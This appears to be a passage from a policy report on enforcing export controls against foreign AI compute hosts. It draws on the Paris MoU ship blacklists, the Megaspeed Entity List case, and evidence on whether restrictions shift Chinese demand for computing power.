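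Sierra Leone's ships had 172 inspections and 10 detentions from 2023 to 2025. At a 7% detention rate, we would expect 172 × 0.07 = 12.04 detentions, with a standard deviation of √(12.04 × 0.93), or about 3.35. Multiplying that by 1.645 gives 5.50. The black limit is therefore 12.04 + 0.5 + 5.50, or about 18, and the white limit is 12.04 − 0.5 − 5.50, or about 6. Sierra Leone is grey because its 10 detentions fall between the two limits.

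Panama is on the white list even though inspectors detained 5.9% of its ships, compared with 5.8% of Sierra Leone's. But Panama had 5,731 inspections, so we can be much more confident that its true rate is below 7%. The formula is statistically sensible, though it makes it harder for a small flag to qualify. The 7% standard is also lenient. The average detention rate in 2025 was 4.18%, so a flag can be on the white list with a worse record than average.

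The Paris MoU plans to change this from July 2027 by comparing detention rates with the overall average, according to its *Information on new RO performance calculation*. The page describes the method for the private firms that certify ships, but says it is consistent with the method for flags. If flags get the same three categories, Panama would drop out of the top one.

### Scoring each ship

The lists are only one part of a score for each ship, which the Paris MoU recalculates every night to decide how often and how thoroughly to inspect it. According to the Danish Maritime Authority's *Ship risk profile*, a ship gets 2 points if it is one of certain types, such as an oil tanker or bulk carrier, 1 if it is more than 12 years old, and 1 or 2 if its flag is black-listed. It gets 2 more if its operating company has a poor record, 1 if its certifying firm has one, and 1 if it has been detained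 two or more times in the past three years. A ship with at least 5 points is classed as high-risk.

A ship's flag affects its risk rating but doesn't decide it alone. A 15-year-old bulk carrier with the flag of Cameroon, which has the worst record on the black list, scores 2 + 1 + 2 = 5 and is high risk. With Panama's flag, it scores only 3. But if its operator also has a poor record, it scores 5 again, even though Panama is on the white list. A new container ship with Cameroon's flag and a good operator scores only 2.

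Dinis, Figueira and Teixeira (2021) point out in *A multiple criteria approach for ship risk classification* that the score is a simple sum of points that don't really measure how important each factor is. There is no obvious reason why being a bulk carrier should add as many points as having a bad operator.

A ship also can't get the best rating, "low risk," if its flag has had too few inspections. The rating requires a flag on the white list, and a flag needs at least 30 inspections in three years to be on any list. Malaysia's ships had eight inspections and no detentions, according to Paris MoU's *Port State Control* (2026), so even a perfectly maintained Malaysian ship can't qualify.

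### What the shipping lists miss

Adding up the figures for each flag in Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) shows how well the lists find bad ships.

| List | Flags | Inspections, 2023–2025 | Detentions | Detention rate | Share of detentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 40 | 45,218 | 1,439 | 3.2% | 74.3% |
| Grey | 19 | 1,677 | 101 | 6.0% | 5.2% |
| Black | 10 | 2,424 | 397 | 16.4% | 20.5% |

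Inspections of ships with black-listed flags were about five times as likely to end in detention as inspections of ships with white-listed flags. The real difference may be smaller, because inspectors check high-risk ships more thoroughly. But nearly three-quarters of the detentions were of ships with white-listed flags, because there are many more of them. An authority that inspected only ships with black-listed flags would have missed most of the dangerous ones.

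A flag's record also depends on where its ships are inspected. Sierra Leone is grey in the Paris region, but Tokyo MoU's *Flag Performance List* (2026), from the equivalent Asia-Pacific group, puts it in the lowest category, with 163 detentions in 1,197 inspections. Its ships in Asia may be worse, or inspectors there may be stricter. Either way, a single label for Sierra Leone would hide the difference.

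A country can also leave the black list without improving. Ukraine and Moldova were on it in Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) but are on none of the current lists, probably because they no longer had the 30 inspections in three years needed to be listed. Moldova had 32 in the earlier period, and 10 of those ended in detention.

Shipowners can respond to a country blacklist by changing flag. *Do Port State Control Inspections Influence Flag- and Class-hopping Phenomena in Shipping?* (Cariou and Wolff, 2011) used six years of data on 7,500 vessels and found that those in relatively bad condition were more likely to change flag. This fits with owners trying to avoid inspections, though owners of old ships may also want lower fees.

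Some shipowners no longer try to sail under a reputable flag. Windward's *Cameroon Pledges Crackdown on Ship Registry Flagging 13% of Dark Fleet Tankers* (2026) reports that 43 vessels moved to Cameroon's flag in 60 days, most of them previously without a valid flag. Windward sells ship-tracking services and has an interest in drawing attention to such cases, but Paris MoU also warns of substandard ships that pass through its members' waters without calling at a port. Their operators have little reason to fear either the black list or a high-risk score. Cameroon promised to remove these tankers after the EU complained, so outside pressure on the flag state may work where port inspections can't.

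### The case for a country list

The first argument for a country blacklist is that it is easy to apply. A chip supplier may not know whom a buyer will serve, but it knows which country it is shipping to, and a buyer can't easily disguise the location of a large data centre. This argument is sound, but it assumes that the chips stay where the supplier sends them.

Supporters of blacklists must also show that a host's country predicts its conduct. Shipping provides some evidence for this, since ships under the worst flags are far more likely to be substandard. But no one has a comparable failure rate for compute hosts in Malaysia or Japan. If hosts followed the same pattern as ships, a blacklist of the worst countries would identify places where violations were more common but still miss most violations.

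Supporters often add that a list pushes governments to reform. FATF's experience suggests that this can work if governments know what they must do to get off the list and are removed once they have done it. But the OECD's experience suggests that governments will do exactly what removal requires, which may be quite different from the reform the list was meant to produce.

A list also has to stay accurate. The Paris MoU updates its lists every year, but if a flag solved all its problems in January 2026, its 2023 detentions would still count against it until July 2027. Updating more often would help, but would also mean relying on fewer inspections. Political lists can go out of date more quickly, because a government that made concessions to get a country listed, or kept off, is reluctant to reopen the question.

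Finally, the benefits have to justify the burden on honest hosts, and an extra hour of checks is easier to justify than a long wait for a licence.

### The case for a test of conduct

A test of conduct avoids much of this unfairness because it restricts the behaviour that the government objects to. A host in Malaysia or Norway would pass if it served no restricted developers and fail if it secretly served one.

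But someone has to find out whom the host serves, and a dishonest host can lie about that. Such lies don't affect a country list, because applying it doesn't depend on what the host says.

Tests also need judgement, which takes time and can be biased. An official must decide whether an investor with 18% of the shares controls a company, or whether a French start-up is training a model "for" a Chinese one. Governments can reduce the need for judgement by setting a numerical threshold, but a host can then stay just under 12 million TPP, much as tax havens signed the twelve agreements required of them and no more.

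Thresholds can still be useful. Limiting each host to 757 H100s for Chinese customers prevents very large clusters, whereas a tax haven's agreement with Greenland may have changed almost nothing. A threshold works best when the easiest way to comply with it also achieves most of what the government wants.

A test of conduct seems better for hosts that can prove whom they serve, while a country blacklist is more useful for hosts that can't or won't. A government could use both by questioning hosts in listed countries and basing its decision on their answers.

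### Combining the two

In a mixed design, a government publishes its criteria first, then lists any country that meets them. For each listing, it publishes the evidence, a review date and the conditions for removal. The Paris MoU comes closest to this design. Its formula, inspection results and yearly timetable are public, and a flag can leave the black list without persuading anyone. FATF does much of this too, but with more room for judgement.

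For compute hosting, the criteria could include whether a country records chip imports, lets inspectors visit data centres, and investigates missing chips. The government would then use the listing as one part of each host's score. Suppose a host gets 2 points for being in a listed country, 2 for refusing to identify its customers, and 2 for being unable to account for its chips, and that the government inspects more closely any host with at least 4 points. A host in an unlisted country such as Japan would get the closer inspection if it refused to name its customers and couldn't account for its chips, but a careful host in a listed country would score only 2 and avoid it.

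These weights are guesses, so Dinis and colleagues' criticism of the ship score would apply here too. A government could improve the weights by inspecting some hosts at random and checking which factors predicted violations. Random inspections would also catch some hosts that had learned to keep their scores at 2.

Some evidence is secret, but BIS could still publish its criteria and the rest of the evidence, and explain more to the listed government in private. The same approach would have answered part of the complaint about the Commission's list. Outsiders still couldn't check the secret evidence, which is a reason to review listings that rely on it more often.

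Another objection, which some officials will consider serious, is that published criteria make it harder to reward friends and put pressure on rivals. But bargaining over a list makes it less informative. The criteria must also apply to allies, or other countries will reasonably treat the list as a tool of foreign policy.

### Why compute hosting is different

The comparison with banks and ships only partly holds. Thousands of banks have to decide how to treat customers from listed countries, and many can't afford to investigate each one. Advanced AI chips come from very few suppliers, and Nvidia, by far the most important, can afford to examine a few hundred large hosts individually, so the low cost of using a list matters less. However, a supplier earns money from every sale, and if one dominant supplier is careless, there may be no other company in a position to notice.

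There is also no shared international standard for compute hosts, so a government whose hosts break only American law can deny that there is anything to reform. By contrast, FATF measures countries against recommendations that most governments have accepted, and port inspectors enforce international treaties on safety and working conditions. BIS can still pressure a host country's government by withholding chips, but it can't count on other governments to apply its list or on local officials to look for violations.

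The biggest practical difference between ships and data centres is that data centres are not regularly inspected. Paris MoU members carried out 16,474 ship inspections in 2025 on ships that came to their ports, but inspectors would have to travel to data centres. Without regular visits, nobody can calculate the failure rate for a country's hosts that a formula like the Paris MoU's requires.

Even with inspections, a country might have too few hosts for the statistics to be useful. At the Paris MoU's minimum of 30 inspections and its accepted rate of 7%, the black limit is about 4.9, so a country would need at least five failures to be blacklisted. A country with four bad hosts out of 30 would stay off the blacklist, though just one of them might have more chips than the other 29 hosts combined. Malaysia, with 117 approved data centre projects, could eventually provide a reasonable sample,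 but six large hosts would be too few, and it would make more sense to inspect them all.

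## What can governments and chip suppliers do to a host?

A government that suspects a host can act against the host, its country or its suppliers. American measures mostly cut off future supplies of chips, software and parts. They require little proof, and some take effect within days, but the host keeps the chips it already has. Switching those off usually requires help from the host's government.

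### Withholding chips

The simplest step is to refuse a licence, which BIS can do without proving that the applicant has broken a rule. BIS can also return an application without action. It did this with ByteDance's and Alibaba's applications for 1.12 million chips, which left the companies without the chips, as a refusal would have. Those chips were for the developers' own sites, but BIS could treat a host's application in the same way.

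Refusing a licence works best in the five countries BIS named in November, where nearly every host without an American parent now needs one for advanced chips. Whether a Japanese host needs a licence generally depends on whom it serves. If BIS suspects such a host of hiding a Chinese customer, it can notify a supplier that particular chips need a licence, according to National Law Review. The duty begins when the supplier receives this "is informed" notice.

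BIS can issue a notice quickly, since it needs neither a new rule nor proof that the host has crossed the computing power threshold. But a notice presumably binds only the companies that receive it, so the host might still buy from a dealer in used servers that has not received one. BIS has had this power over remote access only since 19 November 2026, so it is too early to judge how well it works.

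### How the Entity List works

The Entity List is public, so adding a company to it warns every seller at once. BIS first published the list in 1997 to name organisations that might divert goods to programmes for weapons of mass destruction, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. The grounds are now much broader. Officials need "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that a company has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. They don't have to prove a violation, but the facts must concern the company itself, so its location in Malaysia would presumably not be enough.

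A committee from the departments of Commerce, Defense, State and Energy, and sometimes the Treasury, decides whom to list. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors to Enhance Foundry Due Diligence* (2025), a majority can add a company but removing one requires a unanimous vote, so any one department can keep a host on the list. The announcement also reported 16 additions in China and Singapore, including the AI company Sophgo.

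The Export Control Reform Act lets the government list a host without notice or public comment, so the host may learn of its listing from the Federal Register. The host can then ask to be removed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) estimates that preparing a request takes 15 hours. Persuading every department will probably take much longer, and a wrongly listed host could run out of money before it is removed.

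### What did listing Megaspeed change?

On 23 November 2026, BIS added seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand: Megaspeed, its parent Swiftdata, four Megaspeed affiliates, and Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company owned by Alibaba. According to The Straits Times, Apex had a financial arrangement with Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. Bot Mutiny reports that Alibaba said Apex had never diverted restricted chips, and that Alibaba promised to pursue all legal avenues.

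The listing took effect as soon as BIS put the document on public display, two days before its formal publication, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). By contrast, when the remote access rule came out, companies had 30 days to complete shipments already on their way.

Sellers now need a licence to send any of the seven companies an item subject to the EAR, including software and spare parts as well as AI chips. BIS reviews licence applications with a presumption of denial. It also treats any transaction with a listed company as a red flag, which may lead cautious American companies to stop dealing with those on the list.

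Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the listing may be much weaker than it looks. BIS didn't attach "Footnote 4", a marker that extends an Entity List restriction to foreign-made goods that depend on American technology. TSMC makes most of Nvidia's AI chips in Taiwan, so McGuire argued that the listing would have almost no effect on Megaspeed's ability to buy them. Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* reports that a BIS spokesman disagreed and said that exporting any advanced AI chips to Megaspeed was now unlawful, wherever they were made.

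BIS has the better argument on advanced chips, because a separate worldwide provision already brings them under the EAR. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* points out that the listing also makes licences for them harder to get. Four days before the listing, Megaspeed had become subject to the five-country licence requirement, under which BIS considers applications case by case. Now Megaspeed can expect BIS to refuse them. But the missing footnote could still let it buy less powerful foreign-made chips that the worldwide provision doesn't cover. Those chips would be of little use for training a leading model, though they might run smaller ones.

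### Why did it take so long?

Commerce had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records 18 months before the listing. Senator Maria Cantwell accused the department of delaying restrictions despite repeated national security warnings, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also blamed Commerce, saying four agencies had wanted Megaspeed on the list for months but "Commerce has the pen", according to RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026).

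If Bessent's four agencies were the other members of the committee, they already had a majority. In that case, either the committee never voted or Commerce, which chairs it and publishes the rules, didn't carry out the committee's decision. RedState is a partisan site and doesn't name the agencies, so it is hard to tell which happened. Either way, the voting rule doesn't help much if one department can keep a proposal off the agenda.

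The Departments of Justice and Commerce defended their work in a joint statement on 17 November (Department of Justice, 2026). They gave a timeline of the investigation but, according to RedState, didn't explain why Megaspeed had not been listed. Investigators can have a good reason to wait, because a public listing alerts a suspect, who may then hide evidence. That reason became much weaker in June 2025, when Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed and officials inspected its premises, because by then Megaspeed knew it was under suspicion.

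RedState, citing the New York Times, also reports that the Justice Department asked Commerce Department agents to pause their work. If so, prosecutors may have wanted to protect a criminal case. But a criminal case can take years, and the standard for listing is lower partly so that BIS can cut off the supply of chips before a trial.

Additions to the Entity List may also have paused more broadly. The Megaspeed rule made the first additions since October 2025, according to Reuters, as cited in *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* (Faisal, 2026). The gap began at about the time of a trade truce between the United States and China, which could explain it, though Megaspeed is a Singapore company and Commerce has given no such explanation.

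The New York Times reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had tried to weaken restrictions on chip sales to China, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*. The report describes A201, a Malaysian data centre that is due to open in 2027 and supply a Chinese technology company. Its future operator is a client of Cantor Fitzgerald, a financial firm that Lutnick once led and his sons now lead. This allegation concerns a different host and doesn't explain the delay over Megaspeed.

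How much the delay mattered depends on what Megaspeed bought in the meantime. McGuire says Megaspeed kept buying chips after Nvidia cut it off. Bloomberg's total of $4.6 billion in imports runs to November 2025, five months after Nvidia's decision, but doesn't show how much arrived in those five months.

Republican Senator Pete Ricketts proposed a bill that would have forced a decision on Megaspeed within 30 days. A similar deadline for all cases would make it harder for one department to delay a proposal. It could also force officials to decide before they have inspected a host, so it would work better if they could extend it once and had to tell Congress why.

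### Escaping the list through a new company

A listing names particular companies, so it doesn't include ones created later. Suppose BIS lists a host in Singapore, and the host then sets up a subsidiary in Japan. The subsidiary is a separate company, so under the present rules it doesn't automatically inherit the restrictions. A seller who knows the chips are for the parent would still need a licence, but a seller who checks only the buyer's name wouldn't find it on the list.

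In September 2025, BIS adopted the Affiliates Rule, which extends the restrictions on listed companies to any foreign company in which one or more of them own at least 50% in total. The National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* gives the example of a company that is covered because one listed company owns 30% of it and another owns 20%.

The rule also covers companies further down the ownership chain. If a listed host owns 50% of company A, and A owns 50% of company B, both are restricted. The host's indirect share of B is only 25%, but B is covered because A is restricted and owns half of it.

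The rule was in effect only briefly before BIS suspended it in November 2025 for a year. On 9 November 2026, when the suspension was due to end, BIS extended it through 10 January 2027. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) connects the extension with the trade truce, under which the United States suspended the rule and China suspended its restrictions on exports of rare earth minerals. BIS itself gave no substantive reason. Whether the rule returns in January may therefore depend more on negotiations with China than on how many hosts are using new companies.

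For now BIS has to name each affiliate, as it did with Megaspeed. It also listed Megaspeed's former name, "7Road International", as an alias. Naming companies individually covers the ones BIS knows about, but not those registered later.

Even if the rule were in force, there would be two fairly easy ways to avoid it. The rule counts ownership, not control, so a listed host could hold 49% of a new company and run it through board seats or a management contract. The host's owners could also start a new company themselves. If BIS has listed the host but not its owners, no listed party would own any of the new company, so the 50% test wouldn't apply.

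Registering a new company helps a host less than it used to, at least in Southeast Asia. Since November, a newly registered Malaysian or Singaporean host has needed a licence for advanced chips anyway, and BIS can ask who is behind it. In Japan or Norway, the seller may have to find that out without BIS's help.

### Fines and prosecution

Unlike the Entity List, fines and criminal charges can punish a host for what it has already done, but they require more proof than a listing does. To convict a host's director of smuggling, American prosecutors have to persuade a jury beyond reasonable doubt. Records from suppliers and banks may show where the chips went, but prosecutors also have to show what the director knew.

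In their joint statement, the two departments said that 17 defendants in six investigations had been charged under the Trump administration over the alleged smuggling of semiconductors worth billions of dollars. This count doesn't show how many were convicted. Neither department announced charges against Megaspeed.

Commerce also claimed that its financial penalties had risen eighteen-fold compared with the Biden administration. According to The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026), this figure covers export control cases generally, so it doesn't measure action against AI hosts. One very large settlement could also account for much of the claimed rise.

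A fine has to be large to deter a host that doesn't expect to get caught. Suppose a host earns an extra 50 cents per chip-hour by secretly renting 2,000 chips to a restricted developer. Over a year it makes:

2,000 × 8,760 hours × $0.50 ≈ $8.8 million

If it has a one in ten chance of paying a fine for that year, the fine must exceed $88 million to make the business unprofitable on average. If the United States can collect only half the fines it imposes on foreign hosts, the fine must exceed $175 million. Prosecuting individuals may deter more than fining the company, because a director who faces charges can't safely travel to the United States or to a country that might extradite them.

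A foreign host may have no American office, bank account or other property for the US government to seize. The threat of losing future chips then matters more than a fine, especially to a host that plans to grow. Investors and banks may also refuse to deal with a company that owes the US government money.

### Pressure on the host's country

BIS says it may put foreign persons involved in evasion on the Entity List or temporarily prohibit exports to them. Either measure could apply to a host, a broker or, in principle, a government body, since the Entity List can include government organisations. BIS also threatens import restrictions and other penalties for countries that tolerate evasion.

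The legal basis for these threats varies. BIS can tighten export licensing itself, but import restrictions would presumably need a different law, because the parts of the Export Control Reform Act that BIS relies on concern exports, reexports and transfers. BIS doesn't name such a law in its summary of the rule.

It also doesn't specify how much evidence is needed to conclude that a country tolerates evasion. A single hidden customer in Thailand shouldn't be enough. A better test would be whether the Thai government investigated after receiving specific information about the host. This test would also require Washington to share what it knows.

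Import restrictions are the most powerful of these threats and probably the hardest to carry out. They would hurt Malaysian manufacturers that don't handle AI chips, which gives the Malaysian government a strong reason to act against a host. But they would also hurt American companies that buy from those manufacturers, which gives the US government a reason to hesitate. A host that expects both governments to avoid a trade dispute might not be very worried.

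A threat to an individual host seems more credible than a threat to a whole country because the United States would lose less by carrying it out. BIS can cut off one Thai company without disrupting the rest of US trade with Thailand, and the Thai government may find it easier to cooperate than if the whole country were under threat.

### What suppliers and lenders can do

Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list about 17 months before BIS acted. A supplier can do this without a vote, a published standard or proof, because it is free to choose its customers. The Legal 500 advises companies that depend on one source of chips to treat such a decision as a business risk, because it can come without public notice.

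Suppliers can cut off a host quickly, which can hurt honest hosts. A company on the Entity List can ask for removal and knows who decides, but a host that Nvidia has dropped may have no recourse except a contract dispute, and it might not find out why it was dropped.

It is also unclear how complete Nvidia's ban was. McGuire asked whether it covered Speedmatrix and Megaspeed's other affiliates, and Commerce hasn't answered. Servers also pass through manufacturers and distributors, so a host can buy Nvidia's chips without ordering from Nvidia. Commerce had asked for records of "direct or indirect sales", which suggests it knew this. Faisal reports that Nvidia's directory still listed Megaspeed as an official cloud partner on 24 November 2026. The entry may have been out of date, but it would have misled a distributor who checked it.

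A supplier can also attach conditions to a sale, such as Nvidia's 49% limit on the Chinese business of its Malaysian cloud partners. A more useful condition would let the supplier inspect the host's customer contracts and usage records for as long as the host has the chips. If the host refused, the supplier could withhold new chips, technical support or software updates. Few hosts could easily go without all three, though updates they had already downloaded would keep working.

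Nvidia's incentives are mixed. Dropping a customer means losing sales, possibly billions of dollars' worth if the customer is very large, but a supplier that sells carelessly risks criminal charges and angry investors. An Nvidia shareholder has sued the company's officers and directors over statements related to Megaspeed, though Bot Mutiny notes that the complaint contains only allegations.

Lenders have less to gain from a risky sale, and they can act earlier. Before releasing money for a data centre, they could require the host to name its customers and to agree to repay the loan if BIS lists the host. This would have most effect on hosts with large debts. Under American Compute's cost model, the owner of a debt-financed cluster needs to rent it out about 80% of the time to cover its monthly costs, so a host that lost a customer and fell from 95% to 65% would no longer cover them. Chinese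 banks may be less willing to impose such conditions, and they have provided much of the money for ByteDance's data centres in the region.

### What the host's own government can do

Unlike the US government, a host's own government can send inspectors with a legal right to enter, demand records, seize equipment and arrest people. But it can do this only under its own laws, and serving a Chinese customer usually doesn't break them.

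Singapore has used its fraud laws to deal with this. In the case against the three buyers of Nvidia servers, prosecutors have to prove a lie about the servers' destination, but they don't have to trace every server to a data centre in China. The charges have not been proven. Fraud laws would not help against a host that rents openly to a Chinese developer and tells its supplier, because nobody has lied.

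Fraud cases can also be slow and end with little punishment. Singapore's police spent about a year on the Megaspeed declarations before they gave Alice Huang a stern warning, and the authorities had held her passport for eight months, according to RedState. On 24 November, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that Singapore was still discussing the case with American authorities and did not want companies to use the country as "a conduit".

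Malaysia's export permits and planned disclosure of chip imports let its officials bring a different kind of case. If a host exports chips without a permit, prosecutors only need to prove that it did so, not who lied to whom or who used the chips in China. Permits are therefore well suited to diversion cases, but they don't cover remote access, because the chips stay in Malaysia.

Malaysia's most powerful measure may be its promise to tell data centres not to serve blacklisted companies. If a building owner ends a blacklisted host's lease, the chips lose their power and cooling. An American listing can't directly cut off either. It isn't clear whether Malaysia will require data centres to comply or only advise them to. If it only advises them, a building owner who ends a lease might have to pay for breaking the contract.

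### Chips that are already running

A blacklisted host can keep operating for a long time if local authorities don't act against it. Suppose a host already has 10,000 H100s when BIS lists it. At 40% utilisation, those chips can perform about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP in the next year, enough for a training run above the threshold in the three American state laws.

The lack of spare parts would weaken the host only gradually. If 5% of its chips failed each year and it could replace none of them, it would still have about 8,100 after four years:

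10,000 × 0.95^4 ≈ 8,145

The host could also repair servers with parts from broken ones. Its bigger problem would be competition from hosts that were buying faster chips and could offer the same computing for less. A Chinese developer with few alternatives might keep renting from it anyway.

The same listing could be disastrous for a growing host. A host with 1,000 chips, a half-finished building and a contract to supply 10,000 chips can't fulfil the contract once it is listed, and may not be able to repay its lenders. American tools therefore tend to hurt new and expanding hosts most, even though an established host may be giving restricted developers more computing power.

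The number of inspections is also limited, because each visit to a foreign data centre takes time and needs the local government's permission. If one team spent a week counting the chips and reading the contracts at each of Malaysia's 117 approved data centre projects, it would need more than two years to visit them all. By then the first count would be badly out of date. BIS could visit the largest sites each year and a random sample of the others, but a host that hides a customer at a small site would have a good chance of avoiding a visit.

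### Which tools could enforce a reporting duty?

Most of these powers are poorly suited to enforcing a duty to report large training runs, because export law restricts the supply of chips. A host can hide a French developer's training run without moving or misusing any chips.

| Tool | Could it make a host report training runs? |
|---|---|
| Licence condition | Yes, if the host needs a licence and BIS includes the condition |
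| Entity List | Not directly, though a listing could punish concealment that threatened US national security |
| Fine or prosecution under export law | Only if the host broke a licence condition or lied in an export matter |
| Supplier's contract | Yes, while the host still wants chips or support |
| Pressure on the host's country | Indirectly, by persuading its government to pass a law |
| Host country's own law | Yes, if the law includes such a duty |

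A condition on export licences is the most promising American tool. BIS already requires recipients of certain chips in China to check their customers, so it could require a Malaysian host to report any customer that uses more than 10^26 FLOP. The condition could cover the host's American and European customers too. But BIS would have to explain how such reports protect national security or foreign policy, and a court might be sceptical if the condition only helped New York enforce its own law. The condition also wouldn't reach hosts that need no licence, such as a Norwegian one with no restricted customers.

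Nvidia sells to nearly all of those hosts, so its contracts could require them to report. But it has little reason to collect reports for a government that hasn't asked, and customers might object to Nvidia knowing the size of their training runs. To address that objection, the host could send the reports straight to an authority and only confirm to Nvidia that it did.

The EU's power to fine a provider or take its model off the market applies to the developer and doesn't depend on the host. For a developer that sells nothing in regulated markets, the host country's law is the most reliable way to get a report. That law could also let inspectors see usage records and shut down a host that falsified its records, even if the host needed no more chips.

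## Does restricting hosts reduce access or move it?

Export controls have already moved Chinese demand abroad once. After the first controls, orders for advanced chips fell in China and rose in neighbouring countries, where new data centres rented computing power to Chinese customers, according to National Law Review. The remote access rule could move those customers again, to Europe, the United States or smugglers, or it could leave them with less computing power. By early December 2026, there was only about three weeks of evidence, most of it about planned capacity rather than chips that Chinese developers were already using.

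### What had changed by early December

The clearest effect is a cancelled contract. Moonshot had agreed to pay $150 million to use Nvidia B300 chips in an Indonesian data centre but withdrew after BIS announced the rule, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. At an assumed rent of $5 per chip-hour, $150 million would pay for about 3,400 chips for one year, or 685 for five years. Both are well above the 222 B300s a host can supply without a licence.

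The Jakarta Post's *Chinese AI firm Moonshot reportedly scraps $150m chip deal in Indonesia* (2026) reports that Moonshot had agreed to pay about 50% upfront, when 15% is typical. A developer that accepts such terms probably has no equally good offer elsewhere, so the cancellation may have reduced Moonshot's access to chips.

Suppliers and lenders have also become cautious. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), of the chip supply chain research firm SemiAnalysis, write in *No Red Flags* that Dell and Super Micro have reportedly told customers there that they can't ship servers already on order, and that banks have put related loans on hold.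 Aolani's bankers were reassessing its financing for ByteDance's capacity but could still lend.

SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That total is hard to interpret because a delayed project may go ahead once the host has a licence. The halt in shipments also affects hosts with no Chinese customers, so some of the delayed capacity would never have gone to Chinese developers.

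Some hosts that signed Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips. Chinese access falls if a European cloud company buys the chips for European customers. But if a smuggler buys them and ships them to China, access only moves to a place where the United States can't cut it off.

Chinese developers are looking for other hosts. Tom's Hardware shows that Moonshot was already searching in Europe before the rule, and it has since stepped up that search. Hindustan Times reports that Chinese companies are also exploring access to American and European data centres through local entities without obvious ties to China. These are enquiries, not deals. Industry insiders told the newspaper that such deals would be risky and that clusters large enough to train new models would be hard to find. Hiding a Chinese parent to get more than 12 million TPP in Europe would be evasion, but renting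 openly in the United States could still be lawful because the rule does not cover data centres there.

None of these reports describes a Chinese developer losing chips it was already using. That may change after 17 February 2027. Some existing operators must have permission by that date to continue, according to Lin's account of guidance BIS issued on 1 December.

### Is the shift to Huawei an effect of the rule?

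DeepSeek has been training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to Hindustan Times. It began before BIS released the rule, so the rule can't be the original reason. Moonshot's plan to approach Chinese chipmakers about training, reported by The Business Times, is more likely to be a response to the rule.

Huawei can't quickly replace the chips that Chinese developers lose access to abroad. It planned to make about 750,000 of its latest chip in 2026, far fewer than customers wanted. If Moonshot gets 50,000 of them, other Chinese companies will get 50,000 fewer, so switching to Huawei doesn't increase China's total in the short term.

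Over several years, revenue from more customers could fund more factories and better software. The consultant Paul Triolo told Lin that 2027 will be "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs. A successful V5 would be good evidence that they can, but Huawei would still need to make enough chips for everyone else.

Shortages in China are also poor evidence of the rule's effect, because they began before any host had reached the February deadline. Moonshot suspended new subscriptions in July 2026 and apologised in October for limiting usage. DeepSeek restricted its chatbot in mid-November to free up computing power for training.

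### Forecasts about Chinese models

Moonshot's next flagship, Kimi K4, could be delayed until around the middle of 2027, a person familiar with the company's operations told Reuters, according to The Business Times. That would be about a year after Kimi K3 came out in July 2026.

Zhipu, also called Z.AI, had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, and one source said the rule could push it into the first quarter of 2027 or later. But the model was already behind schedule, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation of their models. If GLM-5.5 comes out in March, it will be hard to tell how much of the delay the rule caused.

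Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, offers a way to separate the two causes. He told Lin that measures against distillation mostly affect post-training, the later stage that refines a model, so they delay intermediate releases first. Limits on rented computing power mainly affect pretraining, the longer first stage behind a new flagship model. Kimi K4 should therefore be a better test of the rule than the next update to K3.

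ChinaTalk estimates that the rule would extend the United States' lead by six months if the Commerce Department enforces it. It doubts that the department will, because President Trump pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang, who had resigned as chief executive during the Megaspeed scandal. BIS expects about a hundred more licence applications a year. If it approves most of the large ones, Chinese developers may lose little access.

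### When does a restriction reduce total access?

The effect on China's total is:

net loss = computing power lost at restricted hosts − computing power gained elsewhere

Suppose hosts abroad stop supplying 1 million of the roughly 6 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk's figures imply for China. If developers find 200,000 elsewhere, China loses 800,000, or 13% of its total, but if they find 900,000, it loses less than 2%. BIS would find the withdrawn capacity much easier to count than the replacements, which developers may hide.

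Restricting a host is most likely to reduce a developer's total access when few other hosts are large enough to replace it. To train a large model, a developer can't replace a linked cluster of 10,000 chips with 100 spare chips at each of 100 hosts. The rule also limits the alternatives because it applies in every foreign country, so a Chinese developer can't lawfully avoid it by moving from Malaysia to Norway.

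The chips also have to be traceable. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* reports that Nvidia now requires hosts to join its Fleet Intelligence tracking system to keep their official partner status. This could help investigators find chips that a struggling host has sold. But a host might give up its partner status and leave the system, and a chip's location doesn't show who is using it.

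Finally, governments have to cooperate, because a developer can rent compute in several countries through different companies. The United States and Singapore struggled to share information about a single company, Megaspeed, so cooperation among a dozen countries would probably be slow.

### When does it only move demand?

Demand is most likely to move when developers have another way to get similar chips at a tolerable cost. The most obvious alternative is American data centres. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may lawfully build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. Tan had warned in May that restricting only foreign hosts would encourage this. Whether such a move would count as a failure depends on the aim of the restrictions, because Chinese developers would keep their computing power but US authorities could monitor and disconnect it more easily.

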